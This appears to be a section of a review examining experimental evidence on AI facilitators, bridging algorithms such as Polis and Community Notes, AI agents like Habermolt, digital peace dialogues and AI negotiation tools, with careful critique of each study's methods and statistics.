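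In the hiring example, suppose the first two members have listed everything on their sheets, while the third has said only that C looks strong. The nudge should then score highest. If the AI asks the third member for specifics, they may reveal A's exceptional rating for collaborations and break the tie. If all three had instead settled on C after two minutes, the AI would probably have named a rival candidate and listed the strengths members had mentioned so far.

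The researchers gave groups either a shared AI that posted to everyone or a separate AI for each member that sent private messages. With either version, 56.5% of groups reached a correct unanimous vote, compared with 32.6% without AI. With the two versions combined, the odds of success were 2.7 times as high as without AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 5.6. The benefit is probably real, but it could be modest or very large.

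It is less clear how the AI produced this benefit. Groups with the shared AI revealed more of the privately held ratings for the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 for groups without AI. Groups with private AIs revealed 1.9, which was not significantly more than without AI, yet they succeeded as often as groups with the shared AI, so revealing more ratings can't be the whole explanation.

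Part of the gain may come from more agreement rather than better judgment. Both versions made groups much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as successful only if all three members chose A. So if two members had already worked out the right answer, an AI that helped win over the third would turn a failure into a success, even though a hiring committee that decides by majority would have appointed the same person either way.

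The AI also had help it wouldn't get in most meetings. It didn't have the candidates' ratings, but its instructions listed the attributes, and the shared version also had information about which member held which ones. The chair of a real committee rarely knows which members have undisclosed information or what it is about. The AI's summaries also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which is how the task defines the winner, so once the members had named the right attributes, they had little left to work out.

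### Dividing money between charities

In the trial by Parisi and colleagues, groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a donation among three charities, a question with no right answer. Each group did this three times, with different charities each time. The donations were real money, $7,200 in total, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over where it went, so members had a reason to agree whether or not an AI was helping them.

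In the main study, each of the 225 groups had one round without AI and one with each of two AI facilitators, in random order. One facilitator summarized the discussion. The other looked for problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and stepped in when it found one. Both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A smaller study of 68 groups compared models from three companies but had no rounds without AI, so it can't show whether having an AI facilitator is better than having none.

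The researchers calculated their consensus score, on which 100 is perfect agreement, as follows:

score = 25 + 75 × (1 − D₁ / D₂)

D₁ is the average squared difference between the shares that any two members give to the same charity. D₂ is the average squared difference between all possible pairs of shares in the group, including shares for different charities. It represents the disagreement one would expect if the members' numbers were unrelated to the charities.

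If two members of a group want to split the money 50/30/20 and the third wants 60/30/10, the group scores 94. The median group without AI scored 91 after its first discussion, so it was already about that close to agreement. In the second and third rounds, the median score without AI was 100.

But this ceiling doesn't fully explain why the AI didn't help. Across all rounds without AI, the lowest quarter of groups finished at about 72 or below, so they had plenty of room to improve. The lowest quarter finished at about 69 or below with the summarizing AI and about 57 or below with the problem-spotting AI. On average, discussion raised the score by 29 points without AI, 32 with the summarizing AI and 26 with the problem-spotting AI, and neither AI differed significantly from no AI.

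The score can also be misleading when members want to divide the money almost equally. If they choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34, they practically agree but score 0, because D₂ is tiny too. This could add noise to the results, but the researchers also measured the plain distance between members' divisions, and that also differed little between conditions.

Participants still preferred having an AI. Some praised its summaries or its questions, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive. One wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard". Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because the number of messages from each member was about as uneven with AI as without it. Groups with AI also sent slightly fewer messages overall, 14 instead of 15.

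A count of messages can't show whether anyone acknowledged a person's point, which may affect whether that person feels included. But in the survey after each round, people didn't report feeling more heard with AI. Their average rating was 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. The preference appeared when they looked back and compared the rounds, and the researchers suggest that it may partly reflect the novelty of having an AI in the chat.

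The AI did affect where the money went. Members of groups considering the Global Fund for Women gave it 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting AI than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. An equal split would give each charity about 33%, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share. Nobody had told the AI to favour or oppose any charity, so this differs from deliberate persuasion.

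Looking for an explanation in the transcripts, the researchers noticed that the AI often repeated a division that one member had proposed, which may have made an unusual suggestion the starting point for everyone else. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it. They also hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and it involved 18 comparisons (nine charities with two facilitators each). Chance would rarely produce a result as strong as the one for the Global Fund for Women, even in 18 tries, but another experiment should check it. If the result holds up, an organization that judged its AI facilitator by consensus scores and satisfaction surveys would miss the effect.

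### Why did the trials disagree?

The charity trial measured how close people's preferences were, so it doesn't really conflict with a trial that measured correct answers. It is harder to explain why only one of the two hidden profile trials found better decisions. Groups without AI succeeded only about a third of the time in both, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference between the two trials. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the AI's effect in the city trial between 23 points worse and 6 points better than no help. For the hiring trial, with both versions of the AI combined, the range is 7 to 41 points better. The city trial was big enough to detect a gain as large as the hiring trial's 24 points.

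That leaves the differences between the trials themselves, and there are many:

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a city | Choose a professor |
| Members' first favourites | All the same, and wrong | All different, and one of them right |
| How to tell which option is best | Members weigh up the facts | Count the exceptional ratings |
| Bonus for a right answer | None | $1.50 each, if the vote is unanimous |
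| What counts as success | A majority chooses the best option | Everyone chooses the best option |
| When the AI speaks | Every 90 seconds and when asked | When an intervention scores above 70 |
| Does it argue against early agreement? | No | Yes |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |

No trial has changed these one at a time, so any explanation based on them is a guess. The task seems the most likely reason. In the hiring trial, one person already favoured the right candidate, everybody knew the rule for choosing, and they earned more money if they all got it right, so new facts could lead to a correct decision fairly easily. In the city trial, all five people shared the same wrong favourite, and the new facts had to change their minds. Córdova and colleagues say their own task would be harder if everyone were given the same wrong favourite.

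They give more credit to their design, which aimed a separate kind of message at each of three known problems. They may be right, but they didn't test the three kinds separately, so nobody knows how much the devil's advocate contributed, if anything. The problem-spotting AI in the charity trial also chose when to intervene and questioned hasty agreement, and it didn't raise consensus. That is only weak evidence against the design, because a tool that questions agreement wouldn't necessarily produce more of it.

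GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4o, which might have helped. Only the smaller study by Parisi and colleagues compared models directly, and consensus didn't differ significantly between Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three were small, fast models from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models available now.

Three trials each randomized one design choice, and none of these choices made a clear difference to the main result. The hiring trial compared private with shared messages, the charity trial compared summaries with problem-spotting, and the city trial compared a human facilitator with an AI one. A more useful experiment would put the hiring trial's facilitator into the city task. This should be fairly easy because Alsobay and colleagues have released their data and software.

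All three trials also brought strangers together for a single session of typed chat. Colleagues who know each other may be more willing to share what they know, or more reluctant to contradict their boss, so an AI might work better or worse with them than with strangers.

### Preparing people before they talk

An AI can also help without joining the discussion. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group chatted for ten minutes about a disputed policy, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Before the chat, some participants spent seven minutes talking to an AI about their own views, others spent seven minutes writing answers to a set of questions, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

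The written questions, like the conversation with the AI, covered what people thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Unlike the written questions, the AI could respond to what a person said. It was instructed to stay neutral and not to praise, criticize or persuade.

One participant supported requiring people to work to keep Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The AI asked how this would work in practice and pointed out that people may need to be healthy before they can work. The participant decided that the requirement seemed somewhat circular, and later told the group that it might unfairly hurt people with health problems.

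The researchers scored the group chats with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates each message on seven things, including whether the speaker gives reasons, responds to others, respects opposing arguments and looks for a compromise. Groups that prepared with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the median video group. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that prepared in writing, and writing alone was no better than the video.

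The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed, where the AI outperformed the video by 0.38 standard deviations. In groups whose members were all on the same side, the AI made no detectable difference.

The scoring is the weakest part of the study. Google's Gemma 4 graded the messages after holding the conversations with participants. People who had just talked with it for seven minutes might have picked up ways of arguing that it rates highly. Scores from Gemini, another Google model, largely agreed with Gemma's. Human raters scored a sample of 108 messages, and their total scores matched Gemma's fairly well (a correlation of 0.70), but their scores for respect for the people a policy affects showed almost no match (0.05). The results would be more convincing if human raters had scored all the chats without knowing how each group had prepared.

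Even if the discussions were better, they didn't clearly produce more agreement. People's opinions moved by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, however they had prepared. The AI mainly made some of this change happen earlier. Before the group chat began, 30% of those who had talked to the AI had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who had watched the video.

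During the chat, the distance between a group's two most opposed members shrank by 0.56 points after the AI, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. The researchers tested whether each figure differed from zero but didn't report a test of whether the three differed from one another, so the AI may not have added anything.

The AI's effect on how people felt about their opponents was small too. Before the discussion, people who had talked to the AI reported understanding the other side's reasons better than people in either of the other conditions did. After the discussion, most such differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the other participants got from the discussion much of what the AI had provided in advance.

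Groups whose members all began on the same side became more extreme during the discussion, however they had prepared. An organizer who wants productive disagreement therefore has to invite people who disagree, because preparing participants with AI can't make up for a lack of opposing views in the group.

### Suggesting better wording

Another way to help individuals is to work on their phrasing. In the best-known experiment, from October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired them with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). In some pairs, one person had help from GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI.

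Before that person sent a message, the AI sometimes suggested three other versions. These might restate the other person's point to show understanding, acknowledge their right to a different view, or be more polite. The writer could send one of these, with or without edits, or keep the original. People accepted about two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

The partners of those who had help rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let their political opponents express and argue for their views. Neither changed their position on guns. The researchers had hoped for this, because they wanted to improve the conversation without manipulating anybody's opinions, but it also means that the tool did not bring people closer to agreement.

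The conversations were also short, and only 44% of participants were in one that ran to its planned length. The researchers chose each person's partner, which made the setting more artificial. Online, people can leave a conversation they dislike and join one with people who agree with them.

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, had 711 people discuss divisive topics in small chat rooms over four short rounds, and let them move between rooms. In some sessions, participants received AI suggestions based only on their own opinions, and they stayed about as sorted by opinion as they had been at the start. In others, the suggestions also took account of the opinions of others in the room, and the rooms became more mixed.

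Many participants used few or none of the suggestions, but the conversations still became more positive, and the more positive conversations helped hold mixed groups together. Huq and colleagues also tried telling people to write this way without any AI, and found no detectable effect on who talked to whom. This suggests that people need help with wording as they write. However, the test without AI took place in May 2026, at least nine months after the main experiment, so other differences between the two occasions could have contributed to the different results.

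Keeping opponents in the same conversation could matter a lot for reaching agreement, since people who have left can't be part of any compromise. But the main result is about who stayed in a room with whom, and it doesn't show whether those who stayed with their opponents came any closer to agreeing with them.

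## Can AI find agreement among thousands of people?

Tools for national consultations have to sort thousands of opinions rather than help a few people talk. Most use bridging, which means looking for statements that opposing groups both approve. They can find such statements, but there is much less evidence that finding them changes anyone's position or changes what governments or warring parties do.

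### How Polis finds common ground

Polis, which dates from 2012, doesn't need an LLM and doesn't read what people write. It works from their votes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the procedure:

1. An organizer posts a question and can add a few comments, so that the first visitors have something to vote on.
2. Participants see one comment at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also write short comments of their own.
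3. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. It fills each gap with the average vote on that comment, and leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven.
4. A statistical method called principal component analysis turns each person's row into a point on a flat map, where people who vote alike are close together.
5. A clustering method divides the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups.
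6. Polis scores every comment by how much each group approves of it.

The results show where the groups agree and also, as *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) points out, which comments best distinguish one group from another. The score for agreement multiplies the groups' approval rates:

score = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ, where P = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

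The added 1 and 2 stop a comment from looking unanimous after a single vote. If its only vote is "agree", P is 0.67 instead of 1. With many votes, P is almost the same as the approval rate.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size:

| Comment | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 0.285 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

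A would win a simple count of votes, but B scores higher in Polis and has majority support in both groups. Multiplying the groups' approval rates doesn't guarantee that a high-scoring comment has majority support in every group, though. A comment with 100% approval in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.40 and beats B.

The score also gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. If 90% of a group of 2,000 and 20% of a group of 20 approve a comment, it scores only 0.18, although 89% of all participants support it. This protects small minorities from being outvoted, but it also lets a very small group lower the score of a comment that nearly everyone else supports.

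The result therefore depends on how Polis divides people into groups. Suppose each group in the table contains two equal camps. The two camps in each group support comment A equally, while comment B has the support of everyone in one camp and 20% of the other. If Polis treats the four camps as separate groups, A scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30, or about 0.08, and B scores 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.04. A now scores higher than B, even though the votes are the same.

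*It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, notes that choosing the number of groups can be difficult even in the best circumstances. Polis also starts each update from its previous grouping, so the order in which votes arrive could affect the result. Before reporting "common ground", an organizer should check whether it holds under a different grouping.

Polis also influences which comments people vote on. It picks the next comment at random, but with odds that depend on this formula:

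priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

N is the number of votes a comment already has. The last factor starts at 9 for a new comment and falls toward 1 as N grows, so new comments get a chance to be seen. E is larger for comments that help to place people on the map. P(agree) favours popular comments, and the squaring strengthens this effect. If 80% of voters agree with one comment and 20% with another, and the two are otherwise alike, Polis is 16 times as likely to show the popular one. A minority's comment may do better than this suggests, because comments that divide people tend to have a high E. Even so, the votes in a Polis report depend partly on which comments the software showed people.

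### Predicting votes that nobody cast

Remesh is a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in conflict zones. Participants answer a question in their own words and then vote on a few of the other answers. Software predicts all the missing votes from the meaning of the answers and the patterns in how people voted (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*). If someone approves "protests should be peaceful", the software will probably predict that they approve "no violence" too. It then uses a bridging method to pick answers with support across groups.

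Most votes in such a system are predictions. In one Remesh dialogue, 307 people gave 306 distinct answers, so there were about 94,000 possible votes. If everyone had voted on 20 answers, the platform would have collected about 6,100 real votes and predicted the other 93%. A report that 70% of participants approve a statement would then rest mostly on predicted votes. The predictions may be good on average, but they are probably least reliable for people with unusual combinations of views.

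The social network X also uses bridging, in its Community Notes system. Users write notes that correct or add context to a post, other users rate them, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. X has published the basic model:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user is, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term captures viewpoint, and is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The software finds the values that best fit the ratings. It uses no other data, so nobody has to label users as left or right.

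An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for everyone, and each user has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. A partisan note has a helpfulness (i_n) of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.6, so its own side rates it 1.0 and the other side rates it −0.2, which in practice means "not helpful". A neutral note has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0, so everyone rates it 0.8. If nine in ten raters share the partisan note's viewpoint, that note has the higher average rating, 0.88 against 0.80. But X judges notes by i_n, which is higher for the neutral note, at 0.5 against 0.1.

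However, an accurate note will stay hidden if one side refuses to rate it helpful. A published note, like a high score on Polis, is evidence that people endorsed a statement, but not that their views moved closer together.

### Which opinions should a decision-maker see?

If a minister has time to read only three of 300 comments, the three with the widest support may not be the best choice. Suppose 200 townspeople all approve the same three comments about buses, and 100 farmers approve only comments about irrigation. The three most popular comments are all about buses. Bridging doesn't help, because no comment has support in both groups.

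Election theory has a rule for this, called justified representation. If n people are represented by k comments, then any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same comment must include someone who approves one of the chosen comments. Here n/k is 100, so the farmers must get a comment about irrigation. The rule also allows two comments about irrigation and one about buses, which overrepresents the farmers. A stricter version, called balanced justified representation, requires each comment to represent roughly the same number of people.

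Hafid and colleagues compared these rules with bridging and with choosing the most approved opinions, the most varied ones or a random selection. They also designed a rule that adds variety to balanced representation. Their data came from Remesh dialogues in which 105 to 307 Americans answered each of six questions about the right to protest. For bridging, they grouped participants by how they described their own politics, from very liberal to very conservative, and chose the opinions with the highest approval in the group that liked them least.

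Two of the questions were controversial: a random set of five opinions left more than 20% of people with none they approved of. On these questions, choosing the most approved opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. The most popular opinions often had the same supporters, so the second and third reached few new people. Bridging did better than popularity, and the representation rules generally did best when only two or three opinions could be chosen. Bridging was still the best at finding opinions with support from every political group, which is what it is designed to do.

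The representation rules lose their advantage when there is room for only one statement. The researchers repeated the comparison with data from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly and found that, when only one opinion was chosen, picking the most approved one left out the fewest people. This follows from the definition, since the people left out by a single opinion are those who don't approve it, though the researchers call the result unexpected. An organizer who insists on one consensus statement therefore loses most of what these rules can offer a minority.

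The study used recorded data, so no participant or official read the selected opinions and judged them. It also counted any predicted approval above 50% as actual approval. The assembly data had complete votes and gave similar results, but each group had only five opinions, which made the problem much easier.

### Sending an AI in your place

Voting on other people's comments takes time, and few people will do it for more than a handful of issues. *Habermolt* instead has an AI agent take part for each user. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins any for which it judges its notes good enough. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements and can add one of its own. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks the winner from the agents' rankings.

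There is no final vote, and the winner can change at any time. When an agent adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents next check in. Users can edit anything their agent has done, and a weekly email highlights the recent action that an LLM rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

By May 2026, the platform's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. The main worry is whether the opinions belonged to the users. The researchers measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while opinions that followed an interview about the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote by themselves began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

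Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran outside the platform, probably with a wider range of LLMs, produced opinions that were just as similar, at 0.747. When an agent lacks information about its user's views, it probably repeats what LLMs tend to say about the topic. The comparison with opinions that followed a topic interview is weak because there were only 33 of them, and people willing to do an interview may already have had more distinctive views. Asking users to write their own opinions and comparing those with their agents' versions would be more informative.

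Users rarely corrected their agents. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents submitted an opinion on the platform ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. A correction also changes only what the agent does in future, so a mistake it has already made in ten deliberations stays in all ten unless the user finds each one.

The researchers also tested whether the winning statements were useful. AI judges rated how well each statement represented the agents and how practical it was, with practicality scored from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The platform's method produced the most representative statements, but they scored only 2.2 for practicality with an OpenAI judge and 1.5 with an Anthropic one. Statements from a single LLM told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

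The researchers conclude that statements can't be both representative and practical, but the size of this trade-off depends on which AI judge is used. The OpenAI judge predicted that agents would prefer the specific statement to a standard one only 26% of the time, compared with 62% for the platform's winner. With the Anthropic judge, the figures were 87% and 93%. So being specific may lose a lot of support or very little, and finding out which would require asking the users, which the researchers didn't do.

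Even if a statement represented users' views perfectly, it would show only that their agents had agreed. The users may never have read it, let alone one another's reasons. Habermolt may therefore be more useful for helping an organizer predict what people are likely to accept than for bringing their views closer together.

### Did governments act on the results?

Small and colleagues describe Taiwan as the place where Polis has mattered most to government decisions. Members of Taiwan's civic technology community set up a consultation platform called vTaiwan after the digital minister asked for a way to deliberate on national issues. vTaiwan used Polis in consultations on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb, online alcohol sales, corporal punishment and the sharing of sexual images without consent. Polis later became part of Join, a platform which half of Taiwan's citizens subscribe to.

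These are real decisions with large potential audiences, and Small and colleagues say that Polis has directly affected legislation. Most of them work for the organizations that develop Polis, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Taiwan later regulated Uber, but it might have done so without the consultation. Governments also choose what to consult on, and they may prefer issues they are already willing to act on.

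A convincing case that the vote influenced the law would trace a comment from the vote to a clause in the law, and show that officials hadn't already planned the clause. It would also include the number of people who voted on Uber, because some Join subscribers may have signed up only for an unrelated petition.

Large numbers of participants can distract from this problem. In Sudan, more than 6,500 people contributed through Polis and another platform, Mersal, to a process run by Tagadom, a coalition of civilian groups. The figure comes from the University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker*, which summarizes a presentation by a practitioner at the peacebuilding organization Build Up. According to the summary, citizens helped to "co-create dialogue outcomes", but it doesn't name any of the outcomes or say whether anyone carried them out.

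### Who takes part in digital peace dialogues?

Peace talks usually involve a few leaders, who may know little about what other people would accept. Digital dialogues let mediators consult hundreds of people who can't safely travel or speak in public. Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, describe several of them, run by the UN or by CMI, a Finnish peace foundation:

| Dialogue | Who took part | What the organizers did with the results |
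|---|---|---|
| UN, Yemen, 2020 | Hundreds of civil society representatives | Used them to inform the UN's mediation |
| UN, Libya, from 2020 | 1,000 young people in the first dialogue, and later the general public | Published them and took them to the negotiators |
| CMI, Sudan, 2023 | Women's groups, then young people and local resistance committees | Not stated |
| CMI, Yemen, 2025 | Young people from a range of political parties and movements | Analysed them for mediators and policymakers |

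The Libyan dialogues were the most closely connected to negotiations. Participants called for an end to foreign intervention and for the country's divided institutions to unite. Stephanie Williams, then the UN's special adviser on Libya, presented the findings to the negotiating parties and the UN Security Council, but Wählisch and Kufus don't identify any concession that a party made because of them.

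The UN's political department has used Remesh in more than 20 settings, with up to 1,000 people at a time, according to CMI's *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion*. Participants are anonymous, which matters where speaking openly could get someone arrested or killed. The guidance notes that poor internet access shuts out rural and displaced people. It also notes that remote participants don't see the trade-offs negotiators have to make, so they may expect too much and reject the eventual deal.

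CMI's 2025 dialogue in Yemen used WhatsApp to address some of the practical barriers. A chatbot asked seven questions, which people could answer with voice messages in Yemeni Arabic. AI tools transcribed and translated the messages, and a program called Talk to the City sorted them into themes and identified the contested claims. Translation errors could affect every later step, but voice messages let people take part who would struggle to type long answers.

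CMI's *Amplifying youth voices in conflict zones* (2025) reports that participants came from 18 governorates and eight parties or political groups, 36.76% were women, and 94.53% completed the survey. These figures suggest that the chatbot was easy to use and reached people with different political affiliations. But CMI gives the percentages to two decimal places without saying how many people they describe, and it reports no measure of whether participants' views moved closer together.

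A mediator who learns from a consultation that people on both sides want a ceasefire can still use that knowledge in talks, even if nobody changed their mind while answering the questions. But the consultation's value then depends on what the negotiators do, and leaders could also use it to appear to listen. Wählisch and Kufus warn about this risk and call for formal links between digital dialogues and decision-makers.

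### Did the parties move?

The clearest case of agreement between political parties involved much simpler software. In 2020 and 2021, CMI helped Libyan political parties write a joint vision of their country in 2040. The facilitators used an ordinary mind-mapping program, which showed the draft on a shared screen and limited it to one small text box. *Leveraging digital methods in the quest for peaceful futures* (Hirblinger, Brummer and Kufus, 2023) describes how the group reached agreement.

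Some participants wanted a federal state and others a centralized one, so they couldn't agree whether to call Libya "unified" or "one country". The facilitators suggested "Libya is one", which both sides could accept. The dispute returned when the group moved to a detailed plan. The parties ratified the vision and the plan only after they removed the question of federalism and left it for a future constitutional process.

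This was a real agreement, and postponing a question can be sensible if it lets people cooperate on others. But the agreement doesn't show that the parties moved closer on the issue that divided them most. The software's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the facilitators, who chose the format, told participants to leave out present-day problems and proposed the key wording.

In Yemen in 2019, CMI used software to help a mixed group of politicians, military and tribal leaders, activists and journalists set priorities for peace. They listed about 20 obstacles and rated each for importance and for how well an earlier national dialogue had addressed it. A chart showed the group's average ratings and how ratings differed between, for example, participants from government and civil society. Participants said they learned few new facts but came away with a shared sense of what mattered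 most. A group of women later turned the priorities into recommendations for the UN envoy's office.

However, the facilitators sometimes adjusted the analysis to make the chart more acceptable to the group. They told participants that the chart showed opinions, not evidence, but some still saw it as scientific. Adjusting the analysis may be a reasonable way to keep a discussion going, but it makes the chart an unreliable measure of how much the group agreed.

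Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter (2021), in *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts*, tried to measure movement in parties' positions directly. They had about 178,000 words of notes from 14 sessions of talks between Yemen's main political groups, six in 2018 and eight in 2019. Their software first sorted the remarks by issue, using keywords such as "independence" and "autonomy" for the question of southern Yemen. It then used BERT, an early language model from Google, to turn what each party had said about an issue into a list of numbers. They used the closeness of two parties' lists as a measure of how close their positions were.

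The researchers report that positions "appear to be converging" between 2018 and 2019, and recommend checking this against the transcripts. But in their own tests, changing 10% of a party's text shifted its position by about as much as the differences between the parties, so the apparent gaps could be mostly noise.

The amount of text is another problem. The lists of numbers for individual words all share a common component, and averaging over more words makes this component stand out. In a simplified model, the similarity between two parties is roughly

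similarity = c² / (c² + σ²/n)

where c is the size of the common component, σ is how much individual words vary, and n is the number of words from each party. If c is 1 and σ is 10, the similarity is 0.50 with 100 words and 0.67 with 200, although neither party has changed its position. The number of words per issue in the Yemen notes roughly doubled from 2018 to 2019, so the measure would probably have risen even if nobody had moved.

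The researchers show the effect with a book of G. K. Chesterton's detective stories and a book of Walt Whitman's poetry. As they average over more words from each, the two books come to look almost the same. They tested this with an older language model than BERT but say the conclusion applies to both. A fair comparison between the two years would use the same number of words from each party in each year, which would be easy to do.

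Parties can also use similar words to express opposing positions. "We will accept a federal state" and "we will never accept a federal state" share nearly all their words, so the software might well place them close together. The tool is more convincing as a way to search the notes. It let the mediators quickly find what a party had said about an issue, when sorting the notes by hand had taken several researchers weeks.

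None of these studies of peace processes compares a dialogue that used the technology with a similar one that didn't. Most of the accounts also come from people with a stake in the work. Wählisch and Kufus both used to work for the UN and have advised CMI. Three people who had worked with CMI wrote the study of its dialogues in Yemen and Libya, and they acknowledge that "no content in this study will be contrary to the organization's interests". They interviewed 22 people and held focus groups with six former participants, which helps explain how the dialogues worked, but they say they did not set out to evaluate whether the methods were effective. Outsiders would struggle to get the same access, because peace talks are confidential.

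Better evidence is possible. An organization that supports many local dialogues could choose at random which ones get a digital consultation first, and have someone independent record each side's written position before and after. Nobody can randomize a national peace process, because it happens only once. But mediators could seal the parties' draft proposals before showing the parties the results of a consultation, then check which clauses changed and ask the negotiators why.

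## Do AI tools help negotiators and people in dispute reach better settlements?

Experiments suggest that AI can sometimes find deals that are better for everyone. Researchers can't rerun a peace process, but they can ask hundreds of people to negotiate the same invented rental contract, or argue over the same basketball jersey, with and without AI. However, the evidence is weaker than some of the headline numbers imply, and nearly all of it comes from games and role play.

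### A better deal or a bigger share

Suppose a café wants to buy a large table from a carpenter, and they have to agree on a price and a delivery date. The table is worth £1,200 to the café if it arrives in two months, but £1,500 if it arrives in two weeks, before the summer rush. Making it costs the carpenter £800 at a normal pace and £900 in a hurry. Here are three deals they might reach:

| Deal | Café gains | Carpenter gains | Joint surplus |
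|---|---|---|---|
| Two months, £1,000 | £200 | £200 | £400 |
| Two weeks, £1,200 | £300 | £300 | £600 |
| Two months, £900 | £300 | £100 | £400 |

Both sides prefer the second deal to the first. Fast delivery is worth £300 to the café and costs the carpenter only £100, so if the café pays £200 extra for it, each gains £100. In the third deal, the café has haggled harder, and its extra £100 comes from the carpenter.

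The café gains the same amount from the second and third deals, so a study that measured only the café's results couldn't show whether an AI finds better deals or moves money from one side to the other.

The second deal is easy to miss because each side knows only its own figures and has reasons to hide them. Splitting the difference doesn't reliably find it. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), tenants negotiated with a landlord over issues such as which utilities the rent includes. The utilities issue had seven options, from nothing to everything. The middle option gave the tenant 55 points and the landlord 65, a total of 120. Including all utilities plus cleaning gave the highest total, 135, but the tenant got 100 of those points and the landlord only 35. A sensible landlord would agree to that only in return for something else, such as a longer lease. So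 negotiators often need to consider several issues at once, and software might help them do that.

### Should the AI advise or take over?

Zhu and colleagues tested their advisor, coach and delegate with 243 people in groups of three. Each player had chips of different colours, and only they knew what each colour was worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Every group played three games, one with each tool, in random order. Players could ignore the tool on any turn.

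| Tool | Change in joint surplus compared with no AI | p-value | p-value corrected for testing three tools | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | .89 | 1.0 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | .51 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | .034 | .10 | 19% |

Groups with the delegate achieved about 0.62 of the maximum joint surplus, compared with 0.537 for groups without AI. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but it is weaker evidence because it was the best result of three. The figure for groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment.

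Another reason to suspect some luck is that the same AI achieved only 0.595 when the researchers had it play all three seats in a simulation. Players in the real games used the delegate for about half of their offers, and it would be surprising if these mixed groups really did better than all-AI groups.

The delegate may have done better than the advisor, which used the same LLM, because players did not filter its offers. People playing this game tend to propose cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which look fair but forgo much of the possible gain. The delegate proposed larger, more lopsided trades, and players who accepted them gained more than players who accepted offers people made themselves. Zhu and colleagues think players with an advisor or a coach filtered out many such offers. With the coach, players kept their original offer about 70% of the time.

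This explanation doesn't fit the advisor's results well. Players asked the advisor for help with 55% of their offers and sent its recommendation unchanged 71% of the time, so roughly 39% of all offers came straight from the AI, compared with 49% with the delegate. If the AI's offers were equally good in both games, the advisor should have raised joint surplus by about 0.067, but the increase was only 0.006. Players may have rejected the most valuable recommendations, or the gap between the two tools may be partly noise.

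Players who never used the delegate to make an offer seemed to benefit from other people using it. They averaged 0.218 of the maximum surplus each, compared with 0.179 for players in games without AI and 0.201 for those who delegated. This fits the idea that the delegate makes good offers to others. But the difference from games without AI was not statistically significant (p = .054, or .16 after correction), and these players had chosen not to delegate, so they may have been better at the game to begin with.

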